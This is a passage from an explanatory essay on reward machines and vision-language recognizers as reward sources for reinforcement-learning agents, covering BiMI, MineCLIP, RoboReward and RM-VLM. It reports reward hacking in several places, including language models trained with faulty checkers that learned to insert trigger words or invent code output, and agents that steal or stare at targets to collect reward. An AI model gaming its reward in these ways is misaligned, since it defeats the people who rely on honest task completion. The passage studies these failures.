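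The proof compares upper bounds, and a looser bound does not necessarily mean a worse agent. It also assumes that definite states show when an instruction is complete, and that an agent credited too early will have to go back and complete the step. The second assumption holds in Montezuma's Revenge, where the door stays locked without the key, but not in the pharmacy, where nothing forces the woman to return to the counter if "paying" is credited too early.

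### When the story is the only reward

All of this assumes that the game gives a true reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With that reward, a recognizer that misses every event does fairly little harm, because the agent can still learn from the game. But an agent like Quixote's learns only from the story. If the game gives no reward, *V\** is zero in every state, and the theorem no longer shows which error is worse, because any reward from the recognizer is an overestimate, even the reward for a real purchase.

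The pharmacy gives a more direct answer. The illustration of Quixote's double match, with a reward of 10 for buying and a one-point cost for asking first, carries over to a recognizer. In place of the two confidences stand TPR, the chance that it reports a purchase when the agent buys, and FPR, the chance that it reports one when the agent steals. Honesty pays on average only if

TPR − FPR > 0.1

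The two errors now count equally. A recognizer that mistakes only 2% of thefts for purchases still leaves the agent better off stealing if it also misses 90% of purchases, because the difference is then 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. This agrees with Harrison and Riedl's deletion test, where the agent stole once the reward for buying was removed.

The same difference appears in work on language models that learn from an unreliable checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write *J* for TPR − FPR and *p* for the probability that the model gives a bad answer. For a common training method they derive

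d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η sets the learning speed and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, bad answers die out, and noise only makes this slower. If *J* is negative, they take over. Training runs on Python problems with artificial noise changed direction at *J* = 0, as predicted. In the pharmacy the turning point is 0.1 because honesty costs an extra step.

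The derivation assumes that the checker's errors are random, but a recognizer's errors are not. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with checkers that each made one consistent kind of mistake. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and ended up about as good as with a perfect checker. Another accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models had stopped improving. A third accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start, still did mostly correct sums, and levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached. When it was "python", they began to write code and make up its output, and their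 accuracy fell almost to zero. The checkers' error rates at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

So false positives are probably the greater danger in a story too, if the agent can easily produce them, for instance by leaning over the counter. If the recognizer only fails to notice payment by phone, the agent can use coins. But if it recognizes no honest way of paying, the agent has no reason to pay, and theft is quicker. False negatives are also common in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes them as the more common error in rule-based checking of mathematics, where rigid rules reject many valid answers.

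### BiMI: one reward per sentence, and less for frequent ones

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is called BiMI, for binary mutual information. For instruction *l*ₖ and recent play τ, the reward is

r = max( 1[score(*l*ₖ, τ) ≥ q̂] − *p*(*l*ₖ), 0 )

The bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches the decision threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise. The agent receives this reward only once per instruction, and the pointer then moves to the next one, so the agent can no longer accumulate reward by hovering near a target. The second term, *p*(*l*ₖ), is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the recognizer judged the instruction fulfilled. If the recognizer reported "climb the ladder" at 30% of those steps, the reward for that instruction is only 0.7.

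The threshold, q̂, comes from a calibration set of pairs known to match, and the stated aim is for at least 90% of true matches to pass. With 100 matching pairs, q̂ should lie near the tenth-lowest score. The printed pseudo-code instead takes the 0.9 quantile, which lies near the tenth-highest score and would let only about ten pairs through. The reported recall of 0.95 to 0.98 fits the stated aim, so the pseudo-code probably contains a mistake, but anyone who copied it would get a very strict recognizer.

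Either way, the calibration uses only matching pairs, so it limits misses but does not guarantee a limit on false reports, the error that BiMI is meant to reduce. Someone also has to collect the matching pairs for each new game.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
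| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The paper reports average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Most of this improvement comes from Minigrid, where Pixl2R's score tripled. On its own, BiMI scored below DEIR in all three games. The best result came from combining the two in Montezuma's Revenge, which beat DEIR alone by more than 50%. Agents in that game also earned much less reward for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid the combination was only about as good as DEIR, and in Crafter it scored below the 16.8 that agents achieved with no added reward.

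The frequency term caused some of the damage in Crafter, where agents have to drink repeatedly to survive, because BiMI reduces the reward for frequent events. A story agent could meet the same problem. Waiting in line may fill half the moments of a visit to the pharmacy and paying only one or two, so even a perfect recognizer would give about half as much reward for waiting. The single reward also makes it easier for the pointer to move by mistake. Under the old quota, it moved only after several steps of similarity, but with BiMI one false report is enough to skip an instruction.

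### Shaping, and why it needs a true reward

A different reply to the problem of false positives is to use the recognizer in such a way that its mistakes cannot change what the best behaviour is. In potential-based shaping, a function Φ(*s*) estimates how close a state is to the goal, and the agent receives

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

on top of the true reward. Moving towards the goal earns something and moving away costs something. Over an episode of *T* steps the intermediate terms cancel:

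Σ γᵗ *F*ₜ = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If Φ is zero in the final state, the total is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy under the true reward stays the best, however wrong Φ is.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained a small network to learn Φ from a vision-language model's choices. The model picked which of two pictures of a simulated robot arm was closer to the goal. On two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, it was right about 48% of the time, no better than always choosing the picture in the same position. The agents still learned slightly faster than with the true reward alone. The researchers then simulated a model that was wrong about every pair. This tended to slow the agents at first, but they eventually learned the task. Adding the model's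 preferences directly as reward, without the subtraction, hindered the agents in three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

Potential-based shaping guarantees that adding *F* to a true reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this doesn't help an agent whose only reward is the story. Without a true reward, only *F* remains, and its total is the same for every policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. If somebody supplied a true reward, such as 1 for getting home with the tablets, shaping would preserve the best policy for that goal. If each extra step makes the reward worth a little less, that policy is to steal the tablets, even with a perfect recognizer for "pays". A story reward is meant to change which behaviour is best, and this kind of shaping can't do that. The recognizer could still help the agent find the complete polite sequence if a person wrote a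 reliable reward for it, but that person would have to write the story-to-state mapping first.

### What question-answering models changed

Newer models that answer questions can judge single pictures much better than CLIP. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 pairs of pictures for each of ten tasks and asked which picture was closer to the goal, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the end of 2024, was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task. CLIP's best result was 67%, and on opening a drawer it chose the wrong picture 93 times out of 100. But Gemma 3, which also answers questions, stayed close to 50% on every task.

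Rewards learned from Gemini's choices also raised the agents' success at milking a cow in Minecraft from 37% with CLIP similarity to 95%, and at hunting a cow from 2% to 52%, with no true reward in training. Each figure comes from three training runs, taken at their best point. The better model explains only part of the gain, because an older method that used the same Gemini model reached 50% and 29%. Chen and colleagues had also added a second reward for progress between two moments. They illustrate its benefit with an agent that has to walk clockwise around a ring, where scoring single pictures fails because no place on the ring is closer to the goal than any other. A trip to the pharmacy poses a similar problem when it starts and ends at home.

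But judging which of two pictures is closer to the goal is easier than judging whether an event has happened. A reward machine needs the second kind of judgement, which again requires a threshold. *VLAW* (2026) used a version of Qwen3-VL fine-tuned to judge from 16 frames whether a robot had succeeded. The model's yes-or-no answers produced too many false successes, so the researchers counted a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this rule sharply reduced the false successes.

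Scoring errors also remain. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel at the end of the video, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled the drawer open.

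## Recognizers trained on collected video: MineCLIP and RoboReward

Huang and colleagues trained a separate recognizer for each game. One recognizer trained on a larger collection of video might serve many tasks. MineCLIP (2022) was trained on the commentary of people playing Minecraft, and RoboReward (January 2026) was trained on scored recordings of robots.

### Commentary as labels

Minecraft players explore a world made of blocks, where they can dig, build, keep animals and fight monsters. Many post narrated videos of their play. For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 of these videos from YouTube, about 33 years of footage with 2.2 billion words of English transcript. They left out videos with fewer than 100 views or shorter than a minute, and those that an automatic filter rated as probably toxic.

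They then searched the transcripts for words on a list of the game's creatures, blocks and items. They cut 640,000 clips of up to 16 seconds around the matches and, instead of labelling them by hand, paired each with the words spoken at that point.

MineCLIP starts from CLIP and adds a part that combines 16 frames into one embedding. For a clip with embedding **v** and its own transcript **t**⁺, training raises

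P(**t**⁺ | **v**) = exp(**v** · **t**⁺ / λ) / Σ exp(**v** · **t** / λ)

The sum runs over **t**⁺ and the transcripts of other clips in the same training batch, and λ controls how strongly the best match dominates. A second term does the same from transcript to clip. The only negative examples in training therefore come from other clips in the batch, and no clip is labelled as a failed attempt, such as "tried to shear the sheep and missed".

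### From score to reward

During play, the recognizer compares the last 16 frames with the task sentence and with sentences for other tasks. For "shear a sheep", the others include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The formula above then gives a probability P for the task sentence, and with *N* sentences in all the reward is

r = max(P − 1/*N*, 0)

With four sentences, a probability of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.25 or less gives none. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, without this correction, success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6%, and success at hunting one fell from 83.5% to zero.

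The probability depends on which alternative sentences someone chose. In the pharmacy, suppose the alternatives to "she buys the tablets" are "she waits in line" and "she leaves the shop". A theft could then score highly as a purchase, because it resembles buying more than it resembles waiting or leaving. Adding "she steals the tablets" might let the recognizer distinguish theft from purchase, but someone has to think of adding it, as with the double match in Quixote.

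When the goal was a static object, such as a doorway, the agent could earn reward by staring at it from a distance. For these tasks, the researchers rewarded the change in P from one step to the next, so staring earned nothing. Agents in training also jerked the camera about, unlike the human players in the videos, which made the reward much less reliable. To discourage this, the researchers penalized abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions.

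### Agreement with code and with people

For eight tasks, the game's internal state shows whether the agent has succeeded. Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's reward with a hand-written one that used information such as the distance to the nearest cow. Agents in all three columns also received a reward for coded success:

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Coded success only |
|---|---|---|---|
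| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The researchers call MineCLIP and the hand-written reward comparable because the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). But a test on eight tasks can easily miss a large difference, and the hand-written reward did better on six of them. MineCLIP's advantage over a reward for coded success alone is clearer. Ordinary CLIP, which was not trained on the Minecraft videos, produced no successes on these tasks.

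Four other tasks had no coded check: finding an ocean, finding a doorway to another world, digging a hole and laying carpet. Human judges assembled 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each, and MineCLIP's labels matched theirs with F1 scores of 97% to 100%. A version that ignores frame order by averaging the frames did at least as well, so these tasks evidently did not test whether the recognizer could follow a sequence. On clips of more complex activities, the main version's F1 ranged from 96% for riding a minecart to 64% for building a house.

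The researchers set the decision threshold using the same 200 attempts. They sorted the average scores into two clusters and took the midpoint between the clusters' centres. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing a number by hand when half the attempts succeed. If every attempt had failed, though, the method would still have split them into two groups and labelled one successful.

MineCLIP both rewarded and evaluated the agents on these four tasks, an arrangement that hid an error in Robbery World. The agents' reported 97.6% success at laying carpet is therefore less reliable than the coded results, although the agreement with human judges makes it more credible.

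### What players leave unsaid

The keywords are names of things, and players can mention a thing without doing anything to it. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that many clips had little to do with their transcripts, and that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the named creature was in view, whatever the agent was doing. An agent meant to hunt a chicken learned to look at the sky and never caught one.

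Jiang and colleagues transcribed the speech again, cut the clips at scene changes, and kept those whose pictures and words matched best. Retraining MineCLIP on the new clips raised success at hunting a chicken from 0% to 15.3%, and a pig from 1.5% to 14.1%. Making the score depend more on how large the named animal appeared raised success further, to 26.1% for chickens and 30.6% for pigs. Results varied a lot between runs, but better pairing of clips and words seems to have helped.

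Using size relies on a human assumption that an agent closer to its target has done more of the task. That assumption is reasonable for hunting but not for paying, since a customer can stand at the counter for ten minutes without buying anything.

Actions that players don't mention are a harder problem to fix. If a player milks a cow while talking about next week's video, the keyword search will probably miss the event. If the clip is collected because of some other word, training may even teach the model that the clip doesn't match the right description, because another player's sentence about milking can appear in the same batch and be treated as a wrong answer. Neither group reports how often this happens.

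Stories leave out similar steps; "She bought the tablets" usually omits opening the door and taking out a purse. When players and storytellers omit the same steps, it does little harm, because nobody queries the recognizer about them. Problems arise with steps that people mention only when they matter. A storyteller writing about good manners might mention that the woman asked before she took the box, but people commenting on ordinary shopping rarely would. A recognizer trained on that commentary would have few examples of the event that separates buying from stealing.

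### RoboReward: failures made from successes

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. Each robot recording comes with a written instruction, so the text at least describes what the robot was meant to do. The model takes the instruction and the whole recording and outputs a score from 1 (nothing relevant has changed) to 5 (every requirement is met). A 4 means one minor requirement is unmet.

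Most recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. The researchers took at most 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in the collection and gave each a score of 5, since a demonstration shows the task done correctly. The other source is RoboArena, where people write tasks, watch robots attempt them and score the results. The researchers converted those scores to the same five-level scale.

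This left them with too few failures, so they made more in two ways:

- **A new instruction for the same video.** A robot that puts a pepper in a pot has failed if the instruction was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that would deserve lower scores, a small language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini rejected those that did not fit the scoring rules.
- **A shorter video with the same instruction.** A recording that stops before the pepper reaches the pot shows an unfinished task.

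Both methods start with a robot doing something competently, so they cannot produce examples of failures such as a gripper slipping off a handle. Natural failures come only from RoboArena, which supplied 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples (16%), all from one type of robot.

Under the scoring rules, failing to let go of an object can be a minor fault. "Towel" and "napkin" may refer to the same cloth, but "sandwich slice" and "toy cheese" may not refer to the same object. The most important rule for stories is that the score depends on the final state, which does not show whether the woman with the tablets has paid. To reward paying, someone would have to make it a separate task and decide when its recording ends.

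### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark has 2,831 recordings. One person checked each label and discarded those that the video did not support. The checker also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the label, which may have made disagreement less likely. The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the label:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

The researchers averaged this over the data sources:

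| Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

These are eight of the 22 models tested, the newest from December 2025. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both had larger errors than GPT-5, so newer general models were not always better.

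Average error is a poor measure of false positives. A model that is one level off in two thirds of cases has an average error of about 0.67. A model that is exactly right in five cases out of six but gives a 5 to a complete failure in the other has the same average error. The second model would be much more dangerous in a reward machine that counts a 5 as "the event happened".

Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by 26% on the Open X-Embodiment recordings but only 9% on RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts. Similarly, training the 4B model without the manufactured failures raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but left its error on RoboArena about the same (0.797 against 0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that the manufactured failures help the model judge a wider range of robots and scenes. They may be right, but the test recordings contain failures made in the same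 way, so some of the gain could come from learning to recognize those failures.

In simulation, the researchers also compared a learned five-level score with a learned yes-or-no reward. Agents learned almost as quickly from the five-level score as from the true reward, but much more slowly from the yes-or-no reward. This is awkward for reward machines, which need yes-or-no signals.

### The decisions inside the data

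| Decision | MineCLIP | RoboReward |
|---|---|---|
| Which events have names | What players said near a word on the list | Instructions for robots, and substitutes written by a language model |
| What counts as a failure | No failures, only other players' sentences | A final state that misses part of the instruction, or a low score from a RoboArena judge |
| Viewpoints | Screens of Minecraft players | A camera outside the robot in 21 of 29 sources |
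| Worlds | Minecraft | Robot arms, mostly at tables and in kitchens |

The reply from supporters of recognizers is that people make these decisions once, and everyone can then use the result. Suppose a coded mapping costs *c* for each environment, while a recognizer costs *F* to train and *a* to adapt each time. Over *n* environments, the recognizer is cheaper if

*n*(*c* − *a*) > *F*

MineCLIP and RoboReward are both free to download, so *F* is close to zero for most users. They need to know whether *a* is smaller than *c*, which depends on how well the recognizer transfers.

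### How far the training carries over

Within Minecraft, applying MineCLIP to a new task required only a new sentence describing it. Fan and colleagues took an agent trained on their twelve tasks and gave it two more, hunting a pig and collecting string from spiders. At first it almost always failed. After further training with MineCLIP's reward, it succeeded 46.0% of the time at the pig task and 36.5% at the spider task. Agents trained from scratch with the same reward and amount of practice reached 0% and 12.5%. The reward carried over to new tasks, but it worked much better for an agent that could already hunt.

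RoboReward's benchmark tests new instructions on familiar robots, since every source in the test set also supplied training examples. Fine-tuning improved the 8B model on 19 of the 23 sources. It made the model worse on three, including a two-armed robot handling towels, where the error rose from 1.085 to 1.394. That source had only 161 training examples, but the model improved greatly on another source with 97, so the small number of examples alone does not explain the result.

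The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the data, with 20 test attempts for each figure:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This is good evidence for reuse across tasks but weaker evidence for reuse on new robots, because the same type of arm appears in 3,826 training examples. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), by another group, tested RoboReward on a simulated robot opening a microwave. The robot succeeded more often with RoboReward than with a coded success reward, but less often than with any of the methods that gave a reward at each step.

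More varied data should help. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a later model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. In six scenes outside the training data, it was 32% better than earlier models, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. Operators often let the camera run after a task was finished, so the researchers still checked ten recordings from each source by hand to find where the task really ended.

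Claims of transfer also need checking against the training data. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes Robometer as working without task-specific training and uses it as a reward in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. But Robometer's training data include recordings from LIBERO, so that result is little evidence of how well it would work in an unfamiliar world.

Coded rules can be reused too. MineDojo has 1,581 tasks with coded success checks, all generated from templates, which is possible because the game already records the player's inventory. A programmer with access to that record may need only one rule for "obtain" and a list of objects. The case for a recognizer is stronger where no such record exists, as with a real robot or a film, but its mistakes are also hardest to check there.

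A pharmacy story would be a harder test of reuse than any of these experiments. The descriptions of RoboReward's sources mention cups, drawers and towels, but no one buying anything or waiting in line. Even within Minecraft, another group using MineCLIP still did some of the work by hand. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) subtracted 21 from MineCLIP's raw score, multiplied the result by 0.005, averaged over 50 steps and gave a reward only when the score reached a new high. It still used a coded inventory check to decide whether the agent had obtained the item.

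## RM-VLM: a model answers a question about each event

MineCLIP and RoboReward each needed training on a large collection of video. For RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon used a general vision-language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, without further training. They asked it a plain question about each proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?", and a reward machine used the answers to track the agent's progress.

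RM-VLM comes closer to a story agent than MineCLIP or RoboReward does, because a story agent would need the same two parts. Its tasks are still commands, such as "Open both the drawer and the window", not stories. Parac and Ardon claim that the method works "without a manually engineered labelling function". Nobody wrote code to look up the drawer's position in the simulator and reward the agent for it, but people supplied a good deal of other information, and the results depend on it.

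### From a command to a reward

In one example, a simulated robot arm is given the command "Place the cube into the drawer and open the window". A language model first reads all the commands for this world and writes the five propositions they need: the drawer is unlocked, the window is unlocked, the drawer is open, the window is fully open, and the cube is in the drawer. It then treats the cube and the window as separate jobs and writes a small reward machine for each. A program combines the two into one reward machine for the command.

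Next, the vision-language model labels where each proposition holds in recorded episodes. For the robot, it labels every tenth frame, and software fills in the labels between. Running such a large model at every step of play would take too much computation, so the researchers train a small image classifier to copy its answers. A single labelling pass over the robot recordings took about 70 hours on a graphics processor.

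In most of the experiments, the agent learns from the recordings alone. The researchers compute the reward that each recorded action would have earned, and a learning algorithm looks for a policy that does better than the recorded behaviour. The same recordings work for every command in a world, because only the reward changes. Learning from a fixed set of recordings also limits reward hacking, because the agent can't keep trying new actions, such as different ways of leaning over the counter, until one is wrongly counted as paying.

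### How good the labels were

The researchers used three worlds. GeoGrid is a 64-cell grid with a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue, and its propositions have the form "the agent is on a red object". OGBench-Scene is the robot's world, where two buttons lock and unlock the drawer and the window. MiniWorld-Pickup shows a room with three balls and three boxes from the agent's point of view. Its propositions describe events, such as "a red object was just picked up".

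The table's column for always answering "no" follows from how often each proposition holds. The other figures are Parac and Ardon's measurements of the vision-language model.

| Proposition | Accuracy | Always "no" | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five | 99.6% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Robot: drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Robot: window unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
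| Robot: drawer open | 74.6% | 68.1% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Robot: window fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% | 42.8% | 40.3% |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| MiniWorld, all five | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The model did worse on the window than a program that always answers "no". The locks were easy, perhaps because a locked handle is red, whereas an open window differs from a closed one only in the position of a panel. Parac and Ardon conclude that the method works best when a picture shows unambiguously whether a proposition holds. They did not test whether rewording the question about the window would have helped.

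The small classifier removed some of these errors. On GeoGrid it was right almost every time, more often than the large model whose answers it was trained on, and on "drawer open" it reached 81.7%. This can happen when mistakes are scattered, because a small network learns the general pattern more easily than the exceptions. On the window it stayed at 58.3%. The large model presumably makes the same mistake on similar frames there, so the classifier learns the mistake as part of the pattern.

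The near-perfect figures for MiniWorld need some explanation, since events are supposed to be harder than states. Objects in this world vanish when the agent takes them, so the researchers showed the model the whole episode and asked in which frame the red box disappeared, rather than whether the agent was picking something up. Software then moved each reported disappearance to the agent's nearest "pick up" action within four frames. During play, the small classifier runs only when the agent uses that action.

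The record of the agent's actions therefore shows when a pickup could have happened, and the recognizer only has to determine whether it worked and what the object was. In a pharmacy with a "pay" action, a recognizer would have little left to do. Without such an action, a person would have to find a visible sign of paying. A box disappearing from the counter would not be enough, because stolen tablets also disappear.

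### A belief instead of a single state

One false report can leave an ordinary reward machine in the wrong state. RM-VLM instead keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the machine might be in.

Let *b*ₜ(*u*) be the probability that the machine is in state *u* at time *t*, and let *o* be the set of propositions that the recognizer reports. The new belief in state *u′* is

*b*ₜ(*u′*) = (1/*Z*) Σ *b*ₜ₋₁(*u*) · *C*(*u*, *u′*, *o*)

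where the sum runs over all the states *u* in which the machine might have been, and *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The term *C* is the probability that the machine moves from *u* to *u′* and the recognizer reports *o*:

*C*(*u*, *u′*, *o*) = Σ P(*L* | *u*) · 1[δ(*u*, *L*) = *u′*] · P(*o* | *L*)

This second sum runs over every set of propositions *L* that might be true. The first factor, called the label prior, is the probability of *L* when the machine is in state *u*. The second is 1 if *L* would move the machine from *u* to *u′*, and 0 otherwise. The third is the probability that the recognizer reports *o* when *L* is the true set, calculated from the recognizer's true and false positive rates for each proposition.

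Suppose the woman in the pharmacy has waited in line and the recognizer reports "paying". She may be paying, in which case the machine should move to its next state, or the recognizer may be wrong. The formula divides the belief between the two explanations according to how likely each is.

In the robot's world, the false positive rates calculated from the table of label quality differ widely between events. The drawer is unlocked in 518 of 1,000 frames, and the model detects about 508 of these. Its precision is 98.7%, so it also makes about 7 false detections in the other 482 frames, a false positive rate of 1.4%. The window is fully open in 361 frames, and the model detects 145 of these. Its precision is 42.8%, so it also makes about 194 false detections in the other 639 frames, a false positive rate of 30%.

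For a single proposition, a "yes" changes the odds in a simple way:

odds after = odds before × TPR / FPR

Suppose that before the model answers, the probability of each proposition is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19.

| Proposition | TPR | FPR | Probability after one "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.0% | 1.4% | about 79% |
| Drawer open | 90.1% | 33% | about 13% |
| Window fully open | 40.3% | 30% | about 6.5% |

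A "yes" about the window is very unreliable, so it correctly changes the belief very little. If errors in different frames were independent, as the update assumes, about fifteen in a row would have the same effect as a single "yes" about the drawer's lock. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a wrong answer is likely to repeat, and the update then counts one mistake as several pieces of evidence.

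The label prior can also expose a false report. In an example by Parac and Ardon, the agent has to reach a red object on GeoGrid, where every object has a colour and a shape. They assume a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the recognizer reports "red" but neither shape, 94% of the belief stays on the starting state, because any red object must also be a circle or a triangle. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has reached its goal rises to 84%.

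At each step, the software uses the belief to compute the expected total reward the machine has given so far, and the agent receives the change in that total. The pharmacy machine gives a reward of 1 for leaving after paying and no other reward. The agent therefore receives the change in the probability that it has completed the polite sequence, which is negative if later frames lower that probability. When the belief is certain at every step, this equals the machine's ordinary reward.

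Later frames can correct a belief about a lasting condition more easily than one about an event. If the recognizer wrongly reports that the drawer is open, it can correct the mistake when later frames show the drawer closed. But if it wrongly reports that the woman has paid, later frames only show her walking to the door, which looks the same whether or not she paid. Most of the steps in a story are events of this kind. Someone could add a lasting sign of payment to the machine, such as a receipt in her hand, but this would only work if the shop gave receipts.

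*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, an earlier paper from the same group, also used beliefs. Its method learns the reward machine from noisy histories as well, and its agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines. But its agents receive an accurate signal when they reach the goal, and a story provides no such signal.

### What the agents learned

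Parac and Ardon compared RM-VLM with three methods that use no reward machine. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the recordings. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shows the vision-language model the frames of an episode in random order and uses the model's estimates of task completion as the reward. The third method asks the model for the first frame at which the whole task is complete and gives a single reward there. The last two use the same Gemma model as RM-VLM and receive the full command.

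The figures are success rates, averaged over five training runs. For the repeated sequence, they are the number of rounds completed as a share of the number completed by an agent trained with true labels.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | |
| Three triangles in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| The same, repeatedly | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
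| All six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Three colours in order, no triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| **Robot** | | | | |
| Open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Cube into drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Cube into drawer, open window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| **MiniWorld** | | | | |
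| Three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| All six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Three balls in order, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM did best on every task, usually by a wide margin. A version that also used GVL to estimate progress towards the machine's next step ended up performing about as well.

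RM-VLM's failures in MiniWorld come mostly from the difficulty of finding and reaching objects in a first-person view, not from the recognizer. Agents trained with true labels reached 0.75 on the three boxes and 0.58 on the balls, almost the same as with the recognizer's labels.

The comparison is not quite even, because RM-VLM had a hand-written machine for each task and a measured error rate for each proposition, while the other two methods that used the vision-language model had only the command and a description of the scene. The results therefore show that RM-VLM as a whole, including the human knowledge built into it, works much better than asking the model about the whole task.

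A smaller test isolates what the machine's memory contributes. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle. The researchers measured how well GVL's progress estimates matched the order of the frames in 200 perfect episodes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GVL scored 0.541. It receives the frames shuffled, so it can't determine from a picture of the agent between the two objects whether the agent has already reached the triangle. The score rose to 0.878 when the researchers made visited objects turn yellow. It was 0.986 when they used the recognizer's labels to split each episode at the moment the agent reached the triangle and ran GVL on each part separately.

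They also tested whether splitting a question helps when no memory is involved. For "reach a red object or a triangle", one combined question scored 0.931 and two separate questions scored 0.944, so splitting made little difference. The advantage of splitting seems to come from memory of what has already happened. GVL shuffles the frames because models tend to give later frames higher scores regardless of content, so the test doesn't show how well a model would do if it received the frames in order.

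### When the labels are wrong

On GeoGrid and MiniWorld, where the labels were nearly perfect, it made little difference how the agent tracked the machine's state. The robot's world separates the methods:

| Robot task | No belief | Belief without a detailed prior | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
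| Cube into drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube into drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Only the closing and locking task fell clearly short of the result with true labels. The researchers point out that it is also the only one in which the recognizer has to detect a closed drawer and a closed window.

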